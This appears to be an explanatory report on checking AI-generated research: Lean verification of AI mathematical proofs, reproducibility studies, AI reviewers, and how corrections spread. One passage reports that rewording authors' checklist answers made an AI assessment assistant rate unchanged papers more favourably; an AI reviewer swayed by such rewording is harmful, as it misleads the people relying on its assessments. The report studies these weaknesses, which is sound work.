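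Successful compilation in Lean does not fully establish a theorem, because an author can leave a gap in the proof by writing "sorry" or add a new axiom. Both have legitimate uses in unfinished work. A reader can spot either one in seconds by running a short command that lists every assumption behind the theorem.

On 10 October Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems. A month later the Xena blogger said that people had still not done the tests systematically, but saw no reason to expect any to fail. The obstacle is a shortage of mathematicians who know both Lean and the relevant subfield, since one of them has to read each statement.

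Several of them worry about the effects of rushing. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) responded to calls to put the whole subject into Lean as fast as possible. They are broadly optimistic about AI but think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. One obvious risk is a subtly wrong definition, which can spread into hundreds of later theorems without Lean flagging it.

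### Experts and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result released later in October showed what experts can do when correctness is no longer the main question. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which a solver has to assign true or false to n variables so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves up to three variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

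Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, and better methods had reduced this to about 1.31ⁿ. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that such improvements have a limit, so that for some fixed number c greater than 1, every method needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case. Disproving it means showing that for every c above 1, even 1.000001, some method takes fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. A disproof might not help with practical problems, because the puzzles may have to be absurdly large before the method is faster.

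OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October that one of its models had disproved the hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The experts who examined the disproof were named, unpaid and not bound by secrecy agreements. They were therefore free to publish any fault they found, and readers could consider who they were and what interests they had, which is rarely possible with conference reviewers.

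The independent advisory group that OpenAI consults on mathematics, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, still objected to a release in which chosen experts saw a result before everyone else. In a statement that theHigherGeometer quoted on 27 October, the group expressed great respect for the scientists but argued that "understanding should develop in the open". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalisation, which by its own account was now complete, so the group saw no scientific reason for further delay. The group does not name the result in the quoted passage, but it most likely meant the disproof announced the day before.

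The group has the better argument. Letting a few specialists look for mistakes in an unchecked proof before thousands of people spend time on it makes some sense, but that reason disappears once Lean has verified the proof. The result still has to be explained, and a few people with early access get a head start on the follow-up papers.

Experts still have to check the formal statement, which takes particular care in this case because it must define an algorithm and a single step. A definition that let a program multiply numbers of any length in one step would make some very hard problems look easy. Lean would accept such a definition, though a computer scientist would immediately recognise the problem with it.

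They can also explain what else the disproof changes. Over more than two decades, researchers have proved many theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no fast method exists for this problem". The proofs are still valid, but their assumption is false, so they no longer rule out fast methods. Someone now has to work out which of these results also follow from a weaker assumption that may still hold, and the Lean file for the disproof doesn't show this.

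### Understanding and credit after the check

A proof can be correct and still teach mathematicians little. Landymore describes the September proof of the Navier–Stokes result as technically correct, but quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Landymore also quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, as saying that the paper was "not written for humans" and didn't teach much as it stood, though it could after serious rewriting.

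The October papers had the same problem. In a post of 18 October, theHigherGeometer quoted a colleague who said that most or all of them were hard to read, even for experts. Someone had asked Anthropic's model Claude to rewrite the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, and got a better version. The colleague asked why OpenAI hadn't done this itself. That is a fair question, since the rewrite apparently took one request. The colleague expected people to understand the proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, all of which would take time.

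In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives a practical reason for understanding the proofs. He thinks their value will come when mathematicians understand the new ideas and apply them elsewhere. He knows of no direct application for any of the results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, but the improvement is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He concedes that people could leave the understanding to AI models too, and that this argument for keeping humans at the centre would then no longer hold.

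Experts also judge how surprising a result is. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote of the zeta-function paper that nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution more modestly, as a way to make two existing methods compatible. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a small technical step can have a large consequence. But only someone who knows the earlier attempts can see why that step was hard.

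Lean also doesn't check whether a proof credits earlier work. A formally correct proof can reproduce somebody's key idea without naming them, much as the TurboQuant preprint failed to mention EDEN. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, mathematicians accused OpenAI of essentially stealing their work, as Landymore reported. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases and says it will pay for workshops on major AI results. Workshops may help people understand the proofs, but a specialist still has to compare each proof with the earlier literature to check its citations, and doing this for 722 papers would take many specialists.

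A new group called the Association for Human Mathematics said that releasing more than 700 documents at once was a display of power rather than scholarship, and it urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted the statement. Marcus's post also includes remarks by Tao, and Marcus retitled it to present their views as complementary.

Aaronson dismissed the association's complaint that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". He imagined G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who sent Hardy pages of unproved formulas. The comparison is a good response to the idea that people need permission to prove theorems, but it is less convincing on the amount of reading involved, because Hardy was dealing with one person and could ask him questions.

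### Conference rules for papers that outrun their readers

STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental policies for its 2027 meeting. Its programme committee explained that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference lists all submissions publicly with their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

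The cap resembles arXiv's limit of two new papers a month, and it can only slow the flow of papers. STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as either of the two previous meetings received. The public list should do more to discourage careless papers, because a careless paper listed under an author's name can hurt their reputation even if the committee rejects it.

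The video is the most interesting of the rules because it requires an author to explain the proof aloud, which neither Lean nor a reference check can do. The test is easy to cheat, since a model can write the script as easily as it wrote the paper, and viewers can't question a recording. But the author will at least have to read the proof first, and other specialists in a small field will quickly notice if the explanation makes no sense.

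## How well warning signs predict that a result will fail

Few people can study a 199-page proof or rebuild a training run before deciding whether a paper deserves their time. They go by features they can see in a few minutes, and some experts have written down the ones they use. Since 2019, researchers have also tested such features by trying to reproduce large numbers of papers and recording which attempts succeeded. Some popular signs predicted little, and most of the best predictors were ones a reader can't see at a glance.

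### Lists for readers in a hurry

In January 2008 several people asked Scott Aaronson about a preprint that claimed a fast method for deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He had not read it, and its author soon retracted the claim. In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, Aaronson then asked how to decide in ten minutes or less whether such a paper is worth reading. Being too strict could mean dismissing another Ramanujan, but being too generous would mean spending a lifetime proofreading the work of cranks.

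Some of his signs concern presentation, such as not using TeX (the standard typesetting program for mathematics), spending pages on textbook material, or dwelling on deep philosophical implications. Others require knowledge of the field, such as a method that looks too weak for the problem or an argument that would also prove something false. For example, a proof that 3-SAT has no fast method is suspect if it would also work for 2-SAT, an easier problem that has one. A commenter remembered raising this objection as a reviewer, and the author replying that the crucial lemma didn't apply to 2-SAT because 2-SAT has a fast method.

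Aaronson guessed that the TeX test alone catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Even if he was right, the test would be useless if correct breakthroughs failed it just as often, and he named two scientists who had written breakthrough papers without TeX. Experts can also disagree about whether a sign is present. One commenter thought that a celebrated and correct paper on testing prime numbers would have failed three of the ten tests, while Aaronson saw a big new idea in it. He warned that a correct paper can fail several tests and that a wrong one can pass all ten.

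### Raff's 255 attempts

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) provided the first large measurement. It covers 255 papers whose methods Raff tried to implement between 2012 and 2017. To test whether a paper's text was enough to reproduce its results, he wrote all the code himself and excluded any paper whose authors' code he had seen before succeeding. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speed-ups, he required only the right order of magnitude, so 300-fold was close enough to 700-fold. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

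Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested whether each one was linked to success. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if the feature made no difference. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the size of each training step.

| Feature | Link with successful reproduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed to write the program | Fewer is better | 10⁻²⁴ |
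| Authors' response to emails | Better if they replied | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Hyperparameters | Better if the paper gives them | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Equations per page | Fewer is better | 0.004 |
| Authors' code | No clear link with its release | 0.21 |
| Conference or journal | No clear link | 0.34 |
| Looks intimidating | No clear link | 0.83 |

Ten of the 26 features had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce only one or two.

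Readability was the strongest predictor of whether Raff could reproduce a paper, but it is not much use to someone skimming a preprint, because he could grade readability only after doing much of the work. He called it excellent if he had needed to read the paper only once to write the program, and low if he had needed six or more readings. He reproduced every paper he graded excellent. Whether a paper looked intimidating, the feature closest to a first impression, did not predict whether he could reproduce it.

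Whether authors replied to email was a better predictor, and it takes a critic little effort to check. Raff emailed authors about 50 papers, often to ask about missing details. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors didn't. The replies may have supplied the missing step, or just encouraged him to carry on, so this doesn't show that silent authors have worse results.

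Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. He blamed most of his failures to reproduce papers on unclear notation and missing steps and settings, so his study is mainly about how well researchers describe their methods. Its results also depend on his own skills and interests. For example, he never reproduced a paper on Bayesian methods, and he advised readers not to conclude much from that.

A year later, Raff asked how long reproduction takes, instead of whether it succeeds, in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020). He knew how long 90 of his successful reproductions had taken. Half took less than about 54 days, but the average was 219 days because a few took years. In his model, excellent readability of the paper cut the time by a factor of 4.5, and low readability multiplied it by 3.7. A critic's failure to reproduce a result within a week is therefore weak evidence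 that the method doesn't work.

Raff also cites Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, who tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommendation systems. They reproduced seven with reasonable effort, but better-tuned baselines could beat six of those seven. Those six would pass a test of reproducibility and still mislead readers about progress, much like the random-reward experiments on Qwen.

### Code, data and settings since 2019

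Raff ignored the authors' code, so he could test only whether people who release code also write clearer papers. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the code where it existed. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight that needed unavailable data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven papers with public code and data, but only five of the 15 with data alone.

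The standard was lenient, as one of the six successes counted even though the team had completed only one of its ten experiments. The sample was also very small. If code made no difference, a split at least this favourable to code would still occur about 3% of the time. Even so, the finding is easy to reconcile with Raff's result. Code greatly helps people repeat the work, but authors who release it don't seem to write papers that are better in other ways.

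Messy or incomplete code was nearly as useful as tidy code. The exception was code released only in compiled form, like two components of Google's chip-placement program, and both papers with such code failed. Poor descriptions of the data were a worse sign. The team reproduced none of the five papers that named a dataset that didn't match the version online, and none of the four that didn't explain how they had divided the data into training and test sets.

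The two studies conflict on hyperparameters. Six of the papers that Gundersen's team tried to reproduce had left some out, and the team reproduced about four of them anyway. Six papers are too few to overturn Raff's finding, and missing hyperparameters matter less to someone who has the code.

Authors now share much more. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had language models read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. The share of experimental papers with public code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. In 2024, 64% had public code and data and 27% had public data only, so the team combined these shares with the success rates from the 2024 study:

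0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers others could reproduce has risen from 28% for 2014, but they call their estimate highly uncertain. It assumes that results from two sets of old papers, one of seven and one of 15, still hold for recent papers. Six of the seven were successes, but with so few papers the true rate could easily lie anywhere from 49% to 97%. They also checked whether the reproducibility checklists introduced by conferences had an effect. Documentation improved faster after the checklist in only 15 of 35 comparisons, which is no better than chance.

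Their models checked only whether a paper mentioned a link to code. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues used an AI agent to examine the repositories of 100 randomly chosen papers. Authors had released code for 87 of them, but the agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only eight. "Code available" can therefore mean anything from a complete experiment to a few files.

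AI agents can run code on a scale that Raff could not have attempted, but their success rates vary widely. *ReproBridge* (2026) covers 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers, all with usable code, and 70.3% of 1,463 reported results were numerically compatible. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), agents turned claims from prominent ICML papers into 167 reproduction plans. They got 132 of the plans to run, but only 19 matched the reported number. Much of this gap probably comes from how each team chose papers and built its tests. In *RECLAIM* (2026), agents did considerably worse without the authors' code, which is consistent with the 2024 study.

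The *PaperDoctor* experiments also included papers written by AI. Agents could run only 18 of the 86 plans for these papers, but 13 of those 18 matched. Code that runs is evidently a poor guide to whether the numbers will match. A failed run also doesn't mean that the authors did something wrong. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers before publication. For 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks, there was no reason to ask the authors for anything. For instance, the data might be private, or the authors might have said in advance that the full experiment would take too long.

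### What missing code is worth

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that a warning sign justifies. It needs a starting probability and two frequencies: how often the sign appears in sound papers and how often in unsound ones. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of breakthrough claims are sound, and that code is missing from 30% of the sound ones and 60% of the unsound ones. Then

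P(sound, given no code) = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 5%

P(sound, given code) = (0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 16%

Of 1,000 such claims, 570 would lack code, and 30 of those would be sound. The other 430 would have code, and 70 of those would be sound. So 70% of the sound claims would come with code, but a claim with code would still probably be wrong. These results depend heavily on the starting probability. If half of all claims were sound, missing code would lower a claim's chance of being sound only to 33%.

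Missing code halves the odds in this example, from 1 to 9 down to 1 to 18. The counts from Gundersen and colleagues happen to give the same factor, since code was missing from five of the 11 papers they reproduced and ten of the 11 they didn't. But a reproduced result isn't necessarily sound, and part of the factor arises because results are easier to reproduce with code. Raff found no clear link between missing code and failure to reproduce when nobody used the code, so missing code may be much weaker evidence about the authors' competence.

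Multiplying several signs together works only if they are independent among sound papers and also among unsound ones. Suppose an incomplete description of the algorithm also appears in 30% of sound papers and 60% of unsound ones. Multiplying would give a paper with both faults odds of 1 to 36, or a chance of just under 3%, but the two faults are almost certainly not independent. A company that keeps its code secret will often keep the details of the algorithm secret too, whether or not the method works.

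Suppose that, among papers without code, 80% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones also have an incomplete description. The chance that a paper with both faults is sound is then

(0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 4.7%

Missing code alone had already lowered the chance that the result would hold up to 5.3%, so the second sign adds almost nothing. A reader who multiplied five such signs as if they were independent would become nearly certain that the result will fail, from a single fact about the company's policy.

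Raff's data show the same problem. When he tested features one at a time, equations, tables and hyperparameters were each correlated with whether a paper could be reproduced. In the 2020 model, which considers all the features together, readability was still significant but those three were not. The comparison is imperfect because that model used fewer papers and predicted how long reproduction took instead of whether it succeeded. But Raff had already found that the most readable papers contained fewer equations, which suggests that his separate tests of readability and equations partly measured the same thing.

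### The case against checklists

Even if someone measured all these frequencies properly, Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, would still object to using the signs to decide which research is valuable. She examined 23 recent papers that connect machine-detectable signals with research quality. In her view, their authors too often show that software can find a signal and then assume that the signal identifies good science.

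Replication is Hullman's best example of a sign that can mislead. A false result can replicate when each new attempt repeats the original's faults, and a real improvement can fail to replicate when the benchmark is too small to show it. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than the Earth-centred one but at first less consistent and accurate, so a filter based on consistency and accuracy would have rejected it. Hullman suspects that requiring consistent gains across many test conditions might have discouraged early work on language models.

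Authors who put effort into displaying such signals also put less into developing better theory, which is harder to score. Some of Aaronson's signs are already easy to remove, because a language model can produce tidy TeX and a respectful survey of earlier work for any theorem, true or false. Warning signs in answers to conference checklists are also easy to remove. Dong and colleagues cite a test of an AI assistant that assesses authors' answers to the NeurIPS checklist. Rewriting the explanations in those answers made its assessments more favourable, although the papers had not changed.

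Signs can favour famous laboratories as well. Aaronson admitted that he would pay more attention to a proof from a leading expert than from an unknown, but he left authors' names off his list because he worried about elitism. Other signs can still depend on who the author is. One commenter proposed distrusting any paper that didn't thank one or two well-chosen experts for reading a draft. Another, who worked outside universities, said that academics almost never answered his letters. An outsider with a correct proof may therefore have nobody to thank. A large laboratory can afford editors, as well as engineers to tidy its code, and readers may forgive it for withholding code that they would demand from a student.

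Supporters of automated checks usually reply that the software only raises flags and a person makes the decision. Hullman answers that busy reviewers tend to rely on whatever a system shows them, and that if the developers can't explain what a flag means, the average reviewer can't be expected to know. Baumann and colleagues, whom she discusses, want to stop AI reviewing until someone has shown that authors can't game it, which she thinks will never happen. She asks developers to state what each signal is supposed to reveal, under what assumptions, and which decision should depend on it. In Bayesian terms, they would have to define "sound" and defend their figures for how often the signal appears in sound work and in unsound work.

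Most of this criticism doesn't undermine Aaronson's use of signs. He used them to decide which papers to read, and without them a reader with ten minutes would probably rely on the author's reputation, which is worse for outsiders. Her argument is much stronger against a conference that uses signs to reject papers automatically. It is also a reason to prefer signs that are hard to fake. Anyone can add a link to a repository, but it's much harder to supply a program that produces the reported numbers on a stranger's computer.

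### How well AI reviewers find flaws

AI reviewers could in principle read every paper closely, which would make it less important to look for warning signs that can be checked in ten minutes. The most careful comparison of AI and human reviewers covers science outside AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

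OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their points were ones no human had raised. The comparison may slightly favour the AI reviewers, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine, presumably including some trivial ones.

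A panel of AI reviewers would be less useful than these scores suggest. Two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two humans, so agreement between them calls for the same caution as warning signs that share a cause. The AI reviewers also lost track of long papers, misjudged the customs of a subfield and exaggerated minor problems. All 82 papers had been good enough to publish, so Kim and colleagues measured the quality of criticism but did not test whether the reviewers could recognise a paper whose main result is false.

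AI seems to be good at checking a paper's code against its text. In the NeurIPS audit by Iversen and colleagues, the agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers examined 120 of them and judged only 1.7% incorrect, and 10% either incorrect or trivial. This accuracy is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed. Most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between the paper and the code, which may or may not affect the conclusion.

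Larger efforts have produced noisier results. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers accepted for ICML 2026. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or disputed claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Authors confirmed and began correcting several of the faults, including a flawed theorem about robustness. But some of the supposed refutations were wrong. The organisers withdrew one finding because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

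AI models do worst when they have to give an overall verdict. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 1,099 research proposals, taken from ICLR submissions with the results removed. They used the original reviewers' soundness scores as the answer key and excluded papers with middling scores or strong disagreement between reviewers. Twelve models had to say whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis.

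| Instructions to the model | Weak proposals approved | Strong proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Reject unless clearly strong | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With ordinary instructions, the average model approved nearly every proposal. If only 10% of proposals were sound, as in the invented example, its approval would raise the chance that a proposal was sound to about 12%. Approval under the strict instructions would raise it to about 17%, roughly as much as the presence of code did, but the average model then rejected almost two thirds of the strong proposals. GPT-5.4, one of the better judges under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal under the strict ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did best under the strict instructions, approving 66% of the strong proposals and 28% of the weak ones.

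The ICLR reviewers' judgments are a questionable standard for the models, because the reviewers had seen the results and the models hadn't. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same text the models were given. Under ordinary instructions, the models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Companies have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

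## What happens to a claim after it has been criticised

A researcher or AI reviewer who finds a flaw in a paper still has to tell people who open the paper a year later. A few corrections appear on the paper's own page, but most appear elsewhere. In studies mostly outside AI, researchers have found that citations to a paper usually fall only slightly after it is refuted, unless a journal retracts it.

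### Where a later reader will see the correction

The Spurious Rewards team rewrote its abstract in February 2026, so anyone who opens the preprint now reads that such gains don't reflect better capabilities. arXiv keeps the earlier versions for comparison. Other results of criticism can be much harder to find from the paper itself:

| Result of the criticism | What a reader of the original paper sees |
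|---|---|
| Revised preprint | The new text, with a link to older versions |
| Withdrawal from arXiv | A notice, usually with a reason, and the older versions |
| Journal note, correction or retraction | A notice on the paper's page, unless the journal later removes it, as *Nature* did with its note on AlphaChip |
| Rejection by a conference | Nothing on arXiv, though ICLR's reviews are on OpenReview |
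| Reply paper | Nothing, unless the reader searches the papers that cite the original |
| Blog post or social media thread | Nothing |
| Engineers drop the method | Nothing |

AMD and the *OScaR* team both left out TurboQuant's QJL step because it did more harm than good, but a programmer who reads only the TurboQuant paper will probably still include it.

Withdrawal is the clearest signal, but it is rare in AI. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) worked with arXiv to collect every paper marked as withdrawn up to September 2024, more than 14,000, and used GPT-4 to sort the explanations. About 40% mentioned a critical error, such as a broken proof or a faulty experiment. Most of the other papers were unfinished or had become part of another publication. Plagiarism accounted for only 136 cases.

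In arXiv's machine-learning category, the withdrawal rate was 1.3%. Rao and colleagues found that the mix of reasons was similar across subjects, so the share of machine-learning papers withdrawn for a critical error is roughly

0.013 × 0.40 ≈ 0.5%

or one in 200. In the 2026 event at which volunteers tested ICML papers with coding agents, an automated judge found a falsified or disputed claim in 23% of them. Some of those findings were wrong, and one bad claim is not always a reason to withdraw a paper. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most authors of seriously flawed AI papers leave them up.

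Mathematicians withdraw far more often, at 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. I doubt that they make more mistakes.

Authors usually have nothing left to defend if their proof is broken, but they can nearly always suggest that an experimental method works under other settings.

### Citations after a failed replication

Citations are a crude measure of belief in a result, because people also cite papers to criticise them or to compare results. But citations are easy to count, and they show roughly how much other work refers to the result.

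The best data come from psychology, where a project published in 2015 repeated 100 highly cited experiments and obtained a significant result in the same direction for only 36%. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 of the original articles. Failed replications reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, too little to distinguish from chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication, which suggests that many of their authors may not have known about it. In *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, Schafmeister (2021) also found little change after 95 replications from the same project, so the two analyses are hardly independent.

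Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations before and after the failure, allowing for the usual rise and fall in citations as papers age. On average, the failure was associated with a 14% decline in citations, from about 24.1 to 20.8.

The decline also grew over time. In the main model, the logarithm of citations drops by 0.15 after the failure and by another 0.09 each year. Five years later, citations would be at about

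e^(−0.15 − 5 × 0.09) ≈ 55%

of their expected level. A more cautious version of the model gives 81%. Some of the remaining citations are critical ones, so approving citations probably fell further. However, Clark and colleagues had no control group, and psychologists were becoming more sceptical of older work in general during these years. Papers that nobody had tried to replicate may have lost citations too.

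Coupé and Reed (2021), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, studied 204 economics papers that others had tried to replicate, 111 of them unsuccessfully. They matched as many as they could with unreplicated control papers of the same age and field and a similar citation history. For example, a paper with 20 citations could differ from its match by at most three over the whole period. They found no sign that a negative replication reduced a paper's citations.

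But close matches are easiest to find for rarely cited papers. Under the strictest rule, half of the replicated papers had six citations or fewer when the replication came out, and a paper with so few citations can't lose many. The result may not apply to a preprint with thousands of citations.

Critics also tend to choose prominent papers, which can make criticism seem to benefit a paper. *In science "there is no bad publicity"* (2012) reports that papers criticised in published comments had far more citations on average than other papers. The difference probably reflects which papers attract comments more than any effect of the comments.

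### Evidence from AI research

The closest evidence in AI concerns whether reproducible papers get more citations. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) returned to the 255 papers he had tried to implement and found that the ones he had reproduced were cited at a higher rate, as were those with public code. People may cite such papers more because they can build on them, which is encouraging about the field's habits, but the study didn't measure what happens to a claim after someone publishes a refutation.

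Raff was partly answering Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), which covered psychology, economics and general science journals. He objected that their model assumes the variance of citation counts equals the mean, when in their data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. When he modelled each field separately, he found no link between replication and citations in the original fields, and a positive one in medicine. Raff's analysis seems more reliable, because a few very highly cited papers can dominate a model like theirs.

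Critical papers themselves do surprisingly well. In *Did AI get more negative recently?* (2022), Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues trained a program on 1,550 hand-labelled abstracts to score papers from −1 (the existing work is basically flawed) to +1 (a new method beats it), then applied it to more than 41,000 papers on machine learning and language processing. Papers scoring −0.3 or below received more citations than the average paper of the same year, and submissions scoring −0.6 or below had a higher acceptance rate.

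Only 69 of some 39,000 papers are very critical (−0.8 or below), so these averages rest on few cases. Many of these critical papers criticise a dataset or a common practice rather than one team's result. The data also leave out critiques that were never written up.

### Why retractions work better

Retraction has a much larger effect. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers in which yearly citations fell by 65% and 69% relative to similar papers. *Self-correction in science* also reports a fall to less than half, although retracted papers still averaged about two citations a year. In *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, Memon, West and O'Connor (2025) found that the relative drop was larger for highly cited papers.

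Part of the difference is that journals retract only the worst papers. But *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* showed in experiments that where a correction appears also matters. Belief in a refuted finding fell sharply when the failed replication appeared in the same journal as the original, or when the original authors conceded, neither of which a critic can bring about alone.

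Conceding an error harms authors less than they may fear. Coupé and Reed describe a study in which a retraction reduced yearly citations to the authors' earlier work by 6.9%, but had no such effect if they had reported the error themselves.

Even a retraction notice doesn't reach everyone. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites research which found that, in biomedical articles, only 5.4% of the passages that cited a paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction. It also cites evidence that retracted papers attract more online attention than comparable papers, and that retraction does little to reduce it. This matters for AI preprints that spread through social media, because people who saw the original post may never see the correction.

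Language models could also learn a retracted result without learning that it was retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a search for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific text used to train models. About a third were there, and for 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

### The proposal for a refutations track

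Machine-learning conferences rarely retract papers. In June 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that conferences should instead create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and the same prestige as the main track. NeurIPS published their proposal as a position paper later that year.

Good criticism can be hard to find. To learn that Doc2Vec's second author had disowned its results, a reader had to piece together comments scattered across the internet. Keller Jordan explained the badly tuned baseline in the 2024 optimiser paper only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a publication about it. The online journal *Distill* published a critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), but the critique has 2% as many citations as the original.

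The 2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a critique that everyone had read would get fewer citations than a paper that started a line of research. Jordan's case is stronger evidence, because knowing about a flaw in a baseline could have saved other teams some work, and he had a reason not to write it up.

Schaeffer and colleagues rely partly on such anecdotes because there is little peer-reviewed evidence about critiques of published papers, and they add that each story probably has another side. They also claim that critical work has a harder time in review, but the results from Beese and colleagues are some evidence against this, at least for critiques that authors submit.

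Under the proposal, a critique would have to address a central claim and offer strong evidence, and critiques of influential papers would count for more. The criticised authors would take part in the review, and the conference would link the accepted critique to the original paper. This link is probably the most valuable part, because few authors in von Hippel's study cited the replications.

One questionable rule in the proposal is that reviewers would reject submissions that only challenge errors of attribution. Jianyang Gao could have submitted his complaint about TurboQuant's unequal speed test, but his complaint about the missing description of rotation might not have qualified by itself. Francesco Orabona's argument that an award-winning method was eight years old, one of the proposal's own examples, might not have qualified either.

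### "Digital frontier justice"

Critics have no official route, so they use blogs and social media, which Schaeffer and colleagues call "digital frontier justice". Its great advantage is speed. ARC Prize published its tests of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model about two months after the preprint appeared, well before a conference could have reviewed them. Anybody can join in, including students and programmers without academic posts.

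Schaeffer and colleagues worry that an author's following can matter more than the argument, and that disputes turn personal. Researchers who don't use a particular platform miss the discussion, and posts can disappear. No independent expert has to examine an accusation before it damages someone's reputation. The criticised authors can point out that their paper passed peer review and the criticism didn't, and then "deny or dismiss valid concerns until public attention wanes".

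People do sometimes examine accusations in public, however. In the LessWrong exchange about low baselines, for instance, Chandak and colleagues eventually agreed that someone should ideally retest all the models in one setup. But this depended on a careful reader joining the discussion and on critics being willing to answer.

OpenReview comments are more permanent than posts and appear next to the reviews, but they still have little force. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a public comment showed that an ICLR 2025 submission had deliberately left out contradictory evidence. They say the area chair recommended rejection, but someone more senior overruled this, and the paper became a spotlight, one of the conference's featured papers. This is one party's version, since Schaeffer wrote the comment. Gao's comment on TurboQuant has also not led to any announced finding by ICLR.

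### Objections to a separate track

In 2021 NeurIPS gave an award to a paper by Rishabh Agarwal and others that re-examined more than 16 prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning and concluded that many of the algorithms weren't the improvements their authors had claimed. Some researchers may see this as evidence that conferences' main tracks already handle criticism of earlier papers well enough. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of the re-examined papers were six years old by then, and the field had wasted a lot of effort in the meantime. They also say that reviewers who don't care about the criticised paper tend to find a refutation of it uninteresting.

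A track could also encourage nitpicking and feuds, or campaigns against researchers who wrote famous papers. The proposed answer is strict standards and a right of reply, as at journals. This would probably deter the pettiest submissions, though rivals with a legitimate point would still have mixed motives, as in the disputes over TurboQuant and AlphaChip.

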